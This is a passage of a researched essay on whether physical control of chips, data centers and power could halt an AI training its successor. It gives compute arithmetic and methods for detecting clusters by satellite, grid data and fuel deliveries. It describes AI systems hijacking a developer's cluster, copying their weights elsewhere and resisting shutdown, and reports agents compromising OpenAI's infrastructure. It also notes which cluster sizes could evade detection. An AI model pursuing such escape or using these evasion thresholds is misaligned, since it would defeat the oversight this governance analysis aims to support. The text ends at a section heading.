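# Whether control of chips, data centers and power can stop an AI from training its successor

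## What training a successor takes, and what it means to stop it

A company gets a more capable AI model by training one, which for the largest models means running many thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. AI companies now give a growing share of this work to their existing models. If a model could do most or all of it, the result would be a *successor*, a model more capable than the AI system that builds it or helps to build it. Many researchers worry that people could lose control of a chain of successors. One proposed safeguard is to restrict the chips, data centers and electricity that training needs. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a government or a data center's owner could in principle withhold any of the three. How well that would work depends on how much hardware a successor needs, which depends on how developers make these models.

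### From raw data to a running model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to get an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training software gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with other examples an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the total work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Compute* is a looser term for computing capacity or the amount of it that a job uses.

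The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the process into stages. The first and usually the largest is *pretraining*, in which developers train the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. *Post-training* starts from that model's weights. Developers fine-tune the model on smaller, chosen sets of data, or apply reinforcement learning, in which software rewards outputs that reach a goal, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. The report rates this stage as only moderately demanding in compute. Developers then add *scaffolding*, software that gives the model tools or memory, or runs copies of it as a team. Running the finished model is called *inference*.

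Pretraining used to account for most of the progress. Since January 2025, according to the same experts, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. So a successor doesn't have to start with a new pretraining run, although the case for physical control is strongest when it does.

Training on this scale needs chips that sit close together, because they have to exchange a lot of data. Developers divide the chips into groups, each of which holds a copy of the model's weights and processes a different share of the training data. After every small step, the groups pool their adjustments so that all the copies stay the same. The model is usually too big for one chip's memory, so the chips within a group also pass intermediate results back and forth during each step. A slow connection leaves expensive chips idle, so developers build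 *clusters*, sets of chips linked closely enough to train one model together, and normally put each cluster in one large data center.

During inference, copies of a model that answer different questions don't need to exchange data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one copy of a leading model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the resulting model takes "only a few". It puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

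Training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it. At a few dozen chips per copy, a cluster of 100,000 chips could run a few thousand copies of the model it has just finished training. If that model can do AI research, its owner gains a few thousand researchers overnight. Serving customers also takes a lot of hardware. Sastry and colleagues reported that most AI compute already goes to inference, so a huge building full of AI chips doesn't prove that a model is being trained there. A stop has to happen before training ends, while the job is tied to a big cluster, because afterwards the weights are a file that a few dozen chips almost anywhere can run.

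### Why a successor worries people

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) breaks this into separate feedback loops. In the fastest, which involves only software, AI improves the methods for making AI, and the better AI improves them again. Forethought estimates that the main delay in that loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model; post-training takes much less time.

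AI systems already do a good part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They did best at checking on training runs and failed three quarters of the time at writing complex inference code. As of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, though they remained much weaker than people at choosing which goals to pursue. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder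 Jack Clark gave odds of more than 60% that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

Rapid progress is more alarming because developers can't yet rely on each new model to behave as intended. OpenAI concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to self-improvement that stays aligned with human aims. Anthropic writes that today's models rarely misbehave, but that their faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. In the same essay, Anthropic says progress could stall, for lack of chips or energy among other reasons, but considers this unlikely. If AI systems did all the research, it expects that the pace of progress would depend entirely on compute and on how fast they found more efficient methods. Human researchers would no longer be the bottleneck, and limiting chips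 would be one of the few ways left to slow progress.

### Three ways it could happen

The phrase "an AI trains its successor" can describe quite different events, and it matters who owns the hardware and who wants the training run to continue.

In a *sanctioned run*, the developer lets its AI build the successor. People inside the company don't have to search for the run, but those best placed to halt it are the ones who chose to start it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. The company decides how long to wait. If it chose not to wait, only someone outside with power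 over its chips, buildings or electricity could physically force it to stop.

A *hijacked run* is one in which the AI uses its developer's cluster without permission. The owner would want to stop the run and could do so, but would first have to notice it. In a partial precedent, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on July 20, 2026, it shut down the service that it used for training. It brought the service back with heavy restrictions, and reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. OpenAI did not describe the agents as training a successor. The episode shows that an owner who knows of a problem can interrupt training at a leading company, but it is much weaker evidence that an owner would notice in time.

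An *outside run* takes place on hardware the developer does not control, arranged by the AI or by people helping it. Barnett discusses future systems that might acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Sastry and colleagues had already noted that, without security precautions, a model working inside its own developer could more easily get access to its own weights. The developer cannot end an outside run alone and may not know that it exists. The need for a large cluster would help most here, because it would force the run to happen where someone could see it.

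### Why chips looked like the thing to control

The modern argument for physical control comes largely from Sastry and colleagues. They wrote mainly about governments overseeing companies, which is closest to a sanctioned run, but their reasoning applies to other runs too. AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argued that four properties make compute the easiest of these to govern, and they rated the other inputs and the finished model on the same properties.

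| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

*Detectable* means that outsiders can find it. A large cluster fills an industrial building, draws tens of megawatts and needs cooling and building permits. Sastry and colleagues caution that some sites could lie underground or inside other industrial plants, and that finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. Anthropic is more pessimistic. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", it writes, and their inputs have many ordinary uses. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because outsiders can spot a data center without knowing that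 a training run is happening inside.

Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable or the power cord. Hackers can steal time on a chip, but the owner can cut them off after detecting them. A published algorithm can't be controlled this way, because anyone can copy it and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies.

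Compute is also *quantifiable* in a way that research talent is not. Regulators can count chips, look up how many operations per second each one performs, and calculate from that whether a given cluster could handle a given training run.

Finally, the supply is *concentrated*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market in designing graphics chips for data centers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC prints the extremely fine circuits on these chips with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. New suppliers would need years and billions of dollars to catch up. This concentration gives governments more control over chips not yet sold than over those already installed.

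A *compute chokepoint* is a chip, data center or power supply that is scarce or concentrated enough for someone to withhold. The trained model is rated low on detectability, so control of these inputs gives leverage only over training. Spreading training across many sites, or better algorithms, could erode that leverage, according to the paper.

### A test for whether a run can be stopped

The four properties describe an input. They don't tell an official, or a company's head of security, whether one particular run can be halted. For that a more pointed test is useful, and the one that follows is this text's own. A training run is *stoppable* if people can find it and halt it before it finishes, and keep it halted. That holds when

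- the run needs more hardware than anyone could gather unnoticed (the hardware condition),
- finding the run and acting against it take less time than the run itself (the time condition), and
- both of these stay true (the lasting condition).

Simple arithmetic ties the hardware and the time together. If a run takes *C* operations in total, and *n* chips each manage *s* useful operations per second, it lasts

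*T* = *C* / (*n* × *s*).

Suppose a training run would take three months on 50,000 chips. On 5,000 of the same chips, it would take two and a half years. Shrinking a run to hide it therefore gives searchers more time to find it, which is the greatest strength of the physical approach. But that advantage disappears if better methods cut *C* tenfold, because the 5,000 chips would then finish in three months. The run would be harder to spot but just as fast as the original. The lasting condition is there because a run that people could stop this year may be impossible to stop a few years later.

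"Before it finishes" is also stricter than it sounds. During training, developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights from which an interrupted run can resume. Barnett notes that ordinary practice leaves many such copies on many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone. Cutting the power therefore only pauses a run. Ending it requires preventing anyone from resuming it on another cluster for as long as the danger lasts. The run also has to be found and stopped somewhat before *T*, because additional compute tends to improve performance less as training goes on, and an interruption in the last week or two would probably leave a model almost as capable as the finished one.

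Barnett's conditions for a legal limit on training compute are the most similar to this test. In his account, such a limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and everything trainable below the limit stays harmless. Those conditions apply to a whole system of rules that governments have already agreed on. The test here covers a single run, with or without such rules, and adds a time constraint. It is also narrower than the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build, which includes the legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. A run can be physically stoppable even if nobody with the authority to stop it is willing to.

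Which conditions matter most depends on whose hardware the run uses. In a sanctioned run, the cluster already exists and its owner is known, so stopping it depends almost entirely on how fast an outside authority could learn what the chips are doing and cut them off. A hijacked run has to be found inside one company, among thousands of legitimate jobs, and the amount of hardware it uses helps reveal it only if someone tracks where the computing time goes. An outside run has to meet the hardware condition in full, and a mistake about how many chips a successor needs would do the most harm in this case.

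## Estimating the chips, power and time a training run needs

Checking the hardware condition means putting a number on it, and engineers begin with the total arithmetic in the run. In the simplest modern design, the dense transformer, every weight helps to process every piece of data, and the total is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP and *N* is the number of weights. *D* is the number of *tokens*, the words or parts of words that the model reads during training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and tracing the error back through the network to adjust the weights takes about four more. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 100 billion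 weights that reads a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, *N* should count only those.

A developer knows *N* and *D* in advance. An outsider usually has to start from the hardware and turn around the earlier formula for the length of a run:

*n* = *C* / (*p* × *u* × *T*),

with *T* in seconds. The useful speed *s* is now split in two: *p* is a chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and *u* is *utilization*, the share of the top speed that the job really achieves. Utilization is well below 100%, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

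Meta's Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on both formulas. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that produces most of the public estimates in this field, reports that Meta trained the model in 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For 405 billion weights, the first formula gives about 16 trillion tokens. The second gives 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each chip, or 40% of the H100's top speed of about 10¹⁵.

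Other runs may use a smaller share of their chips' peak computing speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. They assumed at most 20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers.

### From 320 chips to 320,000

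At the speed Meta achieved, one H100 gets through about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day run therefore needs the following:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s | IT power | Power with cooling | Usual way to get the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.54 MW | Rent them |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 5.4 MW | Rent or buy |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 54 MW | Buy them |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 540 MW | Build a new data center |

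*IT power* is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. The column uses 1,400 watts per chip, twice the H100's rating of 700 watts, to include the processors, network equipment and other hardware around the chip. Epoch AI puts peak demand at 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and losses in power distribution. The two figures agree, because Epoch also estimates that an AI data center draws about 1.2 times its IT power, and 1,700 divided by 1.2 is close to 1,400.

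Newer chips do more computing per watt. Researchers compare chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, using 1.9 gigawatts. That is only about 1,100 watts each, although the chip estimate relies partly on the power figure, so this isn't an independent check. At 1,100 watts, the largest run in the table would need roughly 350 MW, and a search limited to sites of 450 MW or more could miss it.

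The chip counts are also rough. If the developer uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 runs about twice as fast, which could halve the number of chips needed. If utilization is 20% instead of 40%, the number doubles. Both corrections are small compared with the table's range, which spans a factor of a thousand.

The smallest run in that range would draw half a megawatt, about as much as 460 American homes use. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies often rent out hundreds of chips, or a few thousand, for weeks or months at very short notice. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the smallest run would cost one to two million dollars. The largest would cost one to two billion, and few customers could rent that many chips anywhere.

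An inspector would use the second formula in reverse. After finding 10,000 H100s, the inspector could calculate that they would need nine or ten months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about eight years for one of 10²⁷.

### How large the biggest runs are

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Info Data, that is more than 50 million times what GPT-1 took in 2018. The reported number of chips is consistent with this estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would take about four months to do 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a plausible length for such a run.

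Astra's run used about twice as much compute as the run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had listed as the largest known. Models above 10²⁶ FLOP are becoming common. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by early 2027. Epoch AI counts only announced models whose compute it can estimate, so there could be a larger run that it hasn't counted.

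Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Astra, the largest run in late 2027 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1.6 million H100s running for 90 days. OpenAI's next step looks a little smaller. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 400,000 chips were on the way, which would be about a million H100-equivalents if they are Blackwells too.

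A successor doesn't always need more compute than the model before it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could get more from post-training and was in a hurry to release. The 10²⁷ row is a reasonable guess for a developer that uses current methods on a similar scale, but a successor could need less.

Even a 90-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy only about a fifth of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The rest could serve customers or run experiments at the same time.

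If the operator gave the run every chip on the site, and the chips worked together as efficiently as Meta's did, it would finish in 19 days. Such a short run makes the time condition harder to meet, and larger sites will make it harder still. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 runs of GPT-4's size every month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the same site could do the arithmetic for a run of Astra's size in about a week. Adding chips eventually stops helping, because a network has to process many batches of data one after another. But Epoch AI estimates that this would not limit runs smaller than 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is thousands of times Astra's size.

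### Why developers don't train for years

A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but companies rarely make their runs very long. Meta trained Llama 3.1 for 72 days, and outsiders think GPT-4 took about 100. A company that trains for three years risks being overtaken by a rival that starts two years later with better chips, better methods and more money.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the balance lies. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline and buys all its chips on the day the run begins. If it waits, everything it can bring to the run improves at some rate *g* per year, but less time is left. A run of length *L* then achieves a total proportional to

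*L* × *e*^(−*gL*).

The first factor rewards a longer run and the second penalizes an early start. The product is largest when *L* is exactly 1/*g*. Three things improve while the developer waits: the computing power that a dollar buys (*g_H*), the efficiency of training software (*g_S*), and the money available to invest (*g_I*). Their rates add up, so the longest run worth doing is

*T* = 1 / (*g_H* + *g_S* + *g_I*).

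Each *g* is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Algorithms that improve threefold a year, for example, give *g_S* = ln 3, or about 1.1. The limit depends heavily on these rates, and so does the smallest cluster that could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within it:

| Case | Hardware per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Longest useful run | H100s for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates used in 2022 | 1.32× a year | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months | 150,000 |
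| Recent rates | 1.35× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months | 210,000 |
| Chips and budgets frozen, research continues | 1× | 3× | 1× | 11 months | 87,000 |
| Everything slows under a ban | 1.1× | 1.25× | 1.2× | 2 years | 40,000 |

The recent rates for hardware and algorithms come from Epoch AI. The spending rate is the growth in training costs given in its *Trends in AI*. The last two rows are assumptions, since nobody has observed progress under a ban.

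A limit of four and a half months is probably too strict even for today's companies. The formula assumes that a developer can't add chips once a run has begun, but Epoch AI thinks this is possible with some engineering effort. Developers then have much less reason to wait for bigger budgets, and leaving budget growth out of the formula raises the limit to 8.6 months. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a more exact calculation for runs that gain new chips but keep the training method they started with. At the recent rates, it gives a little over six months. The length of actual runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expected it to reach its limit of roughly nine months around 2027.

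A ban on large training runs would loosen the limit on training time. If it slowed growth in hardware, software and spending, as its supporters want, a developer would lose less by starting early and training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* makes the same point about ordinary companies, which could train for more than a year if they expected slower progress or investment. Spread over two years, a run of Astra's size would need 40,000 H100s and about 56 MW of IT power, an eighth of the 90-day cluster and about a fifth of the one at the 4.5-month limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 4,000 chips over the same period.

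So inspectors who enforce a ban should look for clusters several times smaller than the ones companies use today, though they would have two years to find them. This depends largely on whether research slows too. If a ban froze chips and budgets while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of more than 11 months would still be a poor choice, because a run started later with better algorithms would overtake it.

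This limit applies to developers that want the most compute by some date. It isn't physical, so a group with no rivals and no deadline could ignore it. Breakdowns are harder to avoid. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook that Meta's engineers kept for an earlier model, OPT. On a cluster of 128 machines, the engineers couldn't train for more than a day or two before something failed and a person had to fix it.

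People who rent their chips have the opposite incentive. They don't pay for hardware that sits idle before the run, so Sevilla and colleagues expect them to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many more chips. The operator of a hijacked run would have a similar reason to hurry if it expected the chips' owner to cut it off. The longest useful run is therefore a guide to how small a cluster might be, but the size of the largest cluster the operator can access is a better guide to how fast a run might finish.

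### The experiments before the final run

All these figures are for the final run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, a company tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu found that this earlier work takes most of the money. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

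The Chinese figures combine spending from stock market filings with estimates of the compute behind each model, and some of those estimates are rough. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. The shares are also based on dollars, and because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Still, three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

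In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between serving customers and research and development, according to Epoch AI. If a tenth of the research half went to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs would take 5% of the total. Five percent of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is about 87,000 chips running all year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 320,000 chips for a quarter of a year, which is equivalent to 80,000 chips for a full year. OpenAI could therefore do a run of Astra's size without using an unusual share of its compute. SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet that Epoch AI estimated among five leading developers, and its 615,000 H100-equivalents are nearly twice what the run needs.

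The amount of experimental work a successor needs depends on what its builder already knows. A team that has to discover its own methods might spend ten times the cost of the final run. Much of that work consists of separate jobs, and a rule against large runs wouldn't stop the many that are small enough for modest clusters. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. Their evidence is thin, since MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't. But an AI system that has worked inside a leading company could start with far more than a competitor has, including the training code and the results of failed experiments. For such a system, the cost of the final run alone is the safer estimate.

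## Finding the hardware that could carry the run

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP draws about 540 MW if it lasts 90 days, or 67 MW if it lasts two years. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which must be removed from the building. Cooling equipment is therefore the most useful outward sign of an AI data center, and someone with a good satellite image can use it to estimate how much computing the site can do.

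### Reading a data center from above

Epoch AI keeps a public list of large AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how its researchers compile it. They get candidates from company announcements, news reports, social media and earlier databases, then look for them in satellite images. Sometimes they know only which county a data center is in. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

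From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory, so researchers look for a combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Power lines can also reveal a site, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. High-voltage lines almost always run above ground, and burying one is slow, expensive, and hard to hide.

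Air-quality permits for backup generators fill some of the gaps. The generators usually burn diesel, so their owners normally need a permit, and many American local governments post these permits online. A permit typically lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, though the largest AI data centers increasingly install less backup than that.

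To estimate a site's capacity, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans. It has worked out from the specifications of hundreds of products how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Then

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure.

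Epoch AI calculates the number of chips in a data center by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips the data center uses, it assumes the kind the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 170 MW probably uses between 120 and 240 MW. Epoch AI has reliable figures for only a few sites, and it used them to tune its model, so its errors may be larger for unfamiliar kinds of building. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. But an error by a factor of 1.4 hardly matters when judging whether a site could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a few months,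 and missing the site altogether would be a much bigger problem.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much a series of images can reveal about a site in a country that publishes little. Crews began clearing the land in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. An image from June 2025 shows fans spinning on the first building. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above that building's cooling towers, but a crane still stood over the next building. By May, the second building's fans were spinning too and cars were parked outside, and a third building was running by August. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, excluding one zone of the campus that lacks the cooling AI chips need.

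The first building took 20 months from cleared ground to operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the largest American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, though some of the dates are projections. Searchers therefore get at least a year of extra warning if a run needs a new site, but none if it uses an existing one.

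### The largest sites in November 2026

New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, was the largest site by IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's overview of the same sites. The last two columns below follow from these estimates, and the final one assumes that the whole site works on a single run, with chips as busy as Meta's were when it trained Llama 3.1.

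| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 | 35 days |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 850 | 26 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 | 28 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 | 38 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,100 | 1 year |

Each of the four American sites could finish a run of Astra's size in under six weeks. The earlier figure of 19 days for Colossus 2 is based on a higher estimate of its capacity.

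Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power because Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. A large run on those chips would be slower and easier to spot than one on the latest American chips.

Epoch AI finds that since August 2024, the computing capacity of the record site has doubled every seven months, while its power capacity has doubled every ten months. Its computing per watt therefore grows about 1.4-fold a year, which cuts the power needed for a run of a fixed size by about 30%. Anyone who searches for runs by their electricity use has to keep lowering the threshold, even if training methods don't improve.

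### The chips that nobody outside has located

In November 2025, Epoch AI's list had 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44%. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. So sites that aren't on the list probably have between 21% and 70% of the world's capacity.

Most of the computing missing from Epoch AI's list isn't secret. The list largely leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and in the United States it concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller sites are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing. Its researchers rely on public records and images they can buy. An intelligence agency would also have intercepted messages, informants and better images.

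Investigators can use sales records to trace chips that no satellite has found. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and the rest to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the records may not show which building the chips are in.

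A small accounting error could hide enough chips for a very large run. Suppose 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents went missing and ended up in one cluster. At the speed Meta achieved, those 202,000 could do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than xAI used to train Grok 4. A million chips in one place could match Astra's run in a month, and 40,000 could match it in two years. Those 40,000 are 0.2% of the total, and few inventories of things people buy, resell and scrap are that accurate.

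The missing chips would also have to run somewhere. With their servers and cooling, 202,000 H100s draw about 340 MW, and a single site that size would stand out in satellite images. Searching for buildings therefore complements counting chips, because the count limits how much computing could be missing and the search limits how much of it could be in one place.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find AI data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and a small building surrounded by them looks odd. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The main evidence for the 10 MW limit is a test of a computer program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers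 in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

The test also covered only data centers that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A 90-day run would need 320,000 chips, well above that range, but extending the run to two years would reduce the number to 40,000, which is within it. Whether an outside run meets the hardware condition therefore depends partly on how long its operator is willing to wait.

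Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for secret buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, and they expect a government could hide it, which matters if many such sites can train a model together. More than 80% of data center electricity at the time went to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would also find many irrelevant ones. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory onward, searchers would only have to find the chips that already existed when tracking began.

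### Following the electricity

Electricity companies can measure how much power a building uses even if it looks ordinary to a satellite. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, worked out what investigators could learn from American grid data if they had access to it. A cluster that had to complete 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would need about 20,000 H100s and draw 32 MW on average, as much as 26,000 homes. The chip count is half the 40,000 calculated above because Parshall's figure implies chips that run about twice as fast as Meta's did, a speed they could reach with 8-bit arithmetic.

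An AI cluster also runs day and night, so it uses electricity more steadily than most businesses, which close for part of the day. In a sample of 796 buildings, Parshall found only six that used electricity nearly as steadily as a cluster would. An investigator could visit every building with such a pattern.

Electricity companies already find hidden loads much smaller than the 32 MW cluster. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that each of the roughly 4,000 sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about a thousandth of the cluster's load. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, located the growers by comparing the electricity it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

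A large industrial site could hide a cluster's load, but Parshall finds that only about fifty in the United States use enough electricity to hide 32 MW, and inspectors could visit all of them. However, the method needs help from utilities, and Parshall leaves out electricity that never passes through the grid.

Private generators would avoid the grid, but MIRI argues on its If Anyone Builds It site that someone would notice the fuel deliveries. The site estimates that diesel generators would burn about one tank truck of fuel a day to power 10,000 advanced AI chips, and about 20 tank trucks a day to power 200,000.

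MIRI's estimate of one truckload of diesel is probably too low. A diesel generator gets about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, and a large tank truck holds around 38,000 litres, so one truckload provides about 150 megawatt-hours. That is roughly what 10,000 H100s use in a day at 700 watts each, counting the chips alone. Running the servers and cooling as well would take nearly three truckloads.

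| Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Total power | Truckloads of diesel per day |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 H100s for 90 days | 540 MW | 85 |
| 40,000 H100s for two years | 67 MW | 11 |
| Parshall's 20,000 H100s for two years | 32 MW | 5 |

Eighty-five tank trucks a day, or one every 17 minutes around the clock, would be very hard to keep secret for three months. Five or eleven a day might pass for normal traffic at a busy industrial site, but over two years they would add up to thousands of deliveries, which drivers and a supplier would know about and invoices would record. This applies only to fuel delivered by road, so a site without tank trucks could still have generators.

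MIRI claims that governments could find every relevant data center, but only as long as training a leading model still takes more than 100,000 chips. The evidence supports this claim for fast runs of that size. A search could well find a slow run on 20,000 to 40,000 chips too, but it would need utilities, inspectors and sales records as well as satellites.

### Knowing what the chips are doing

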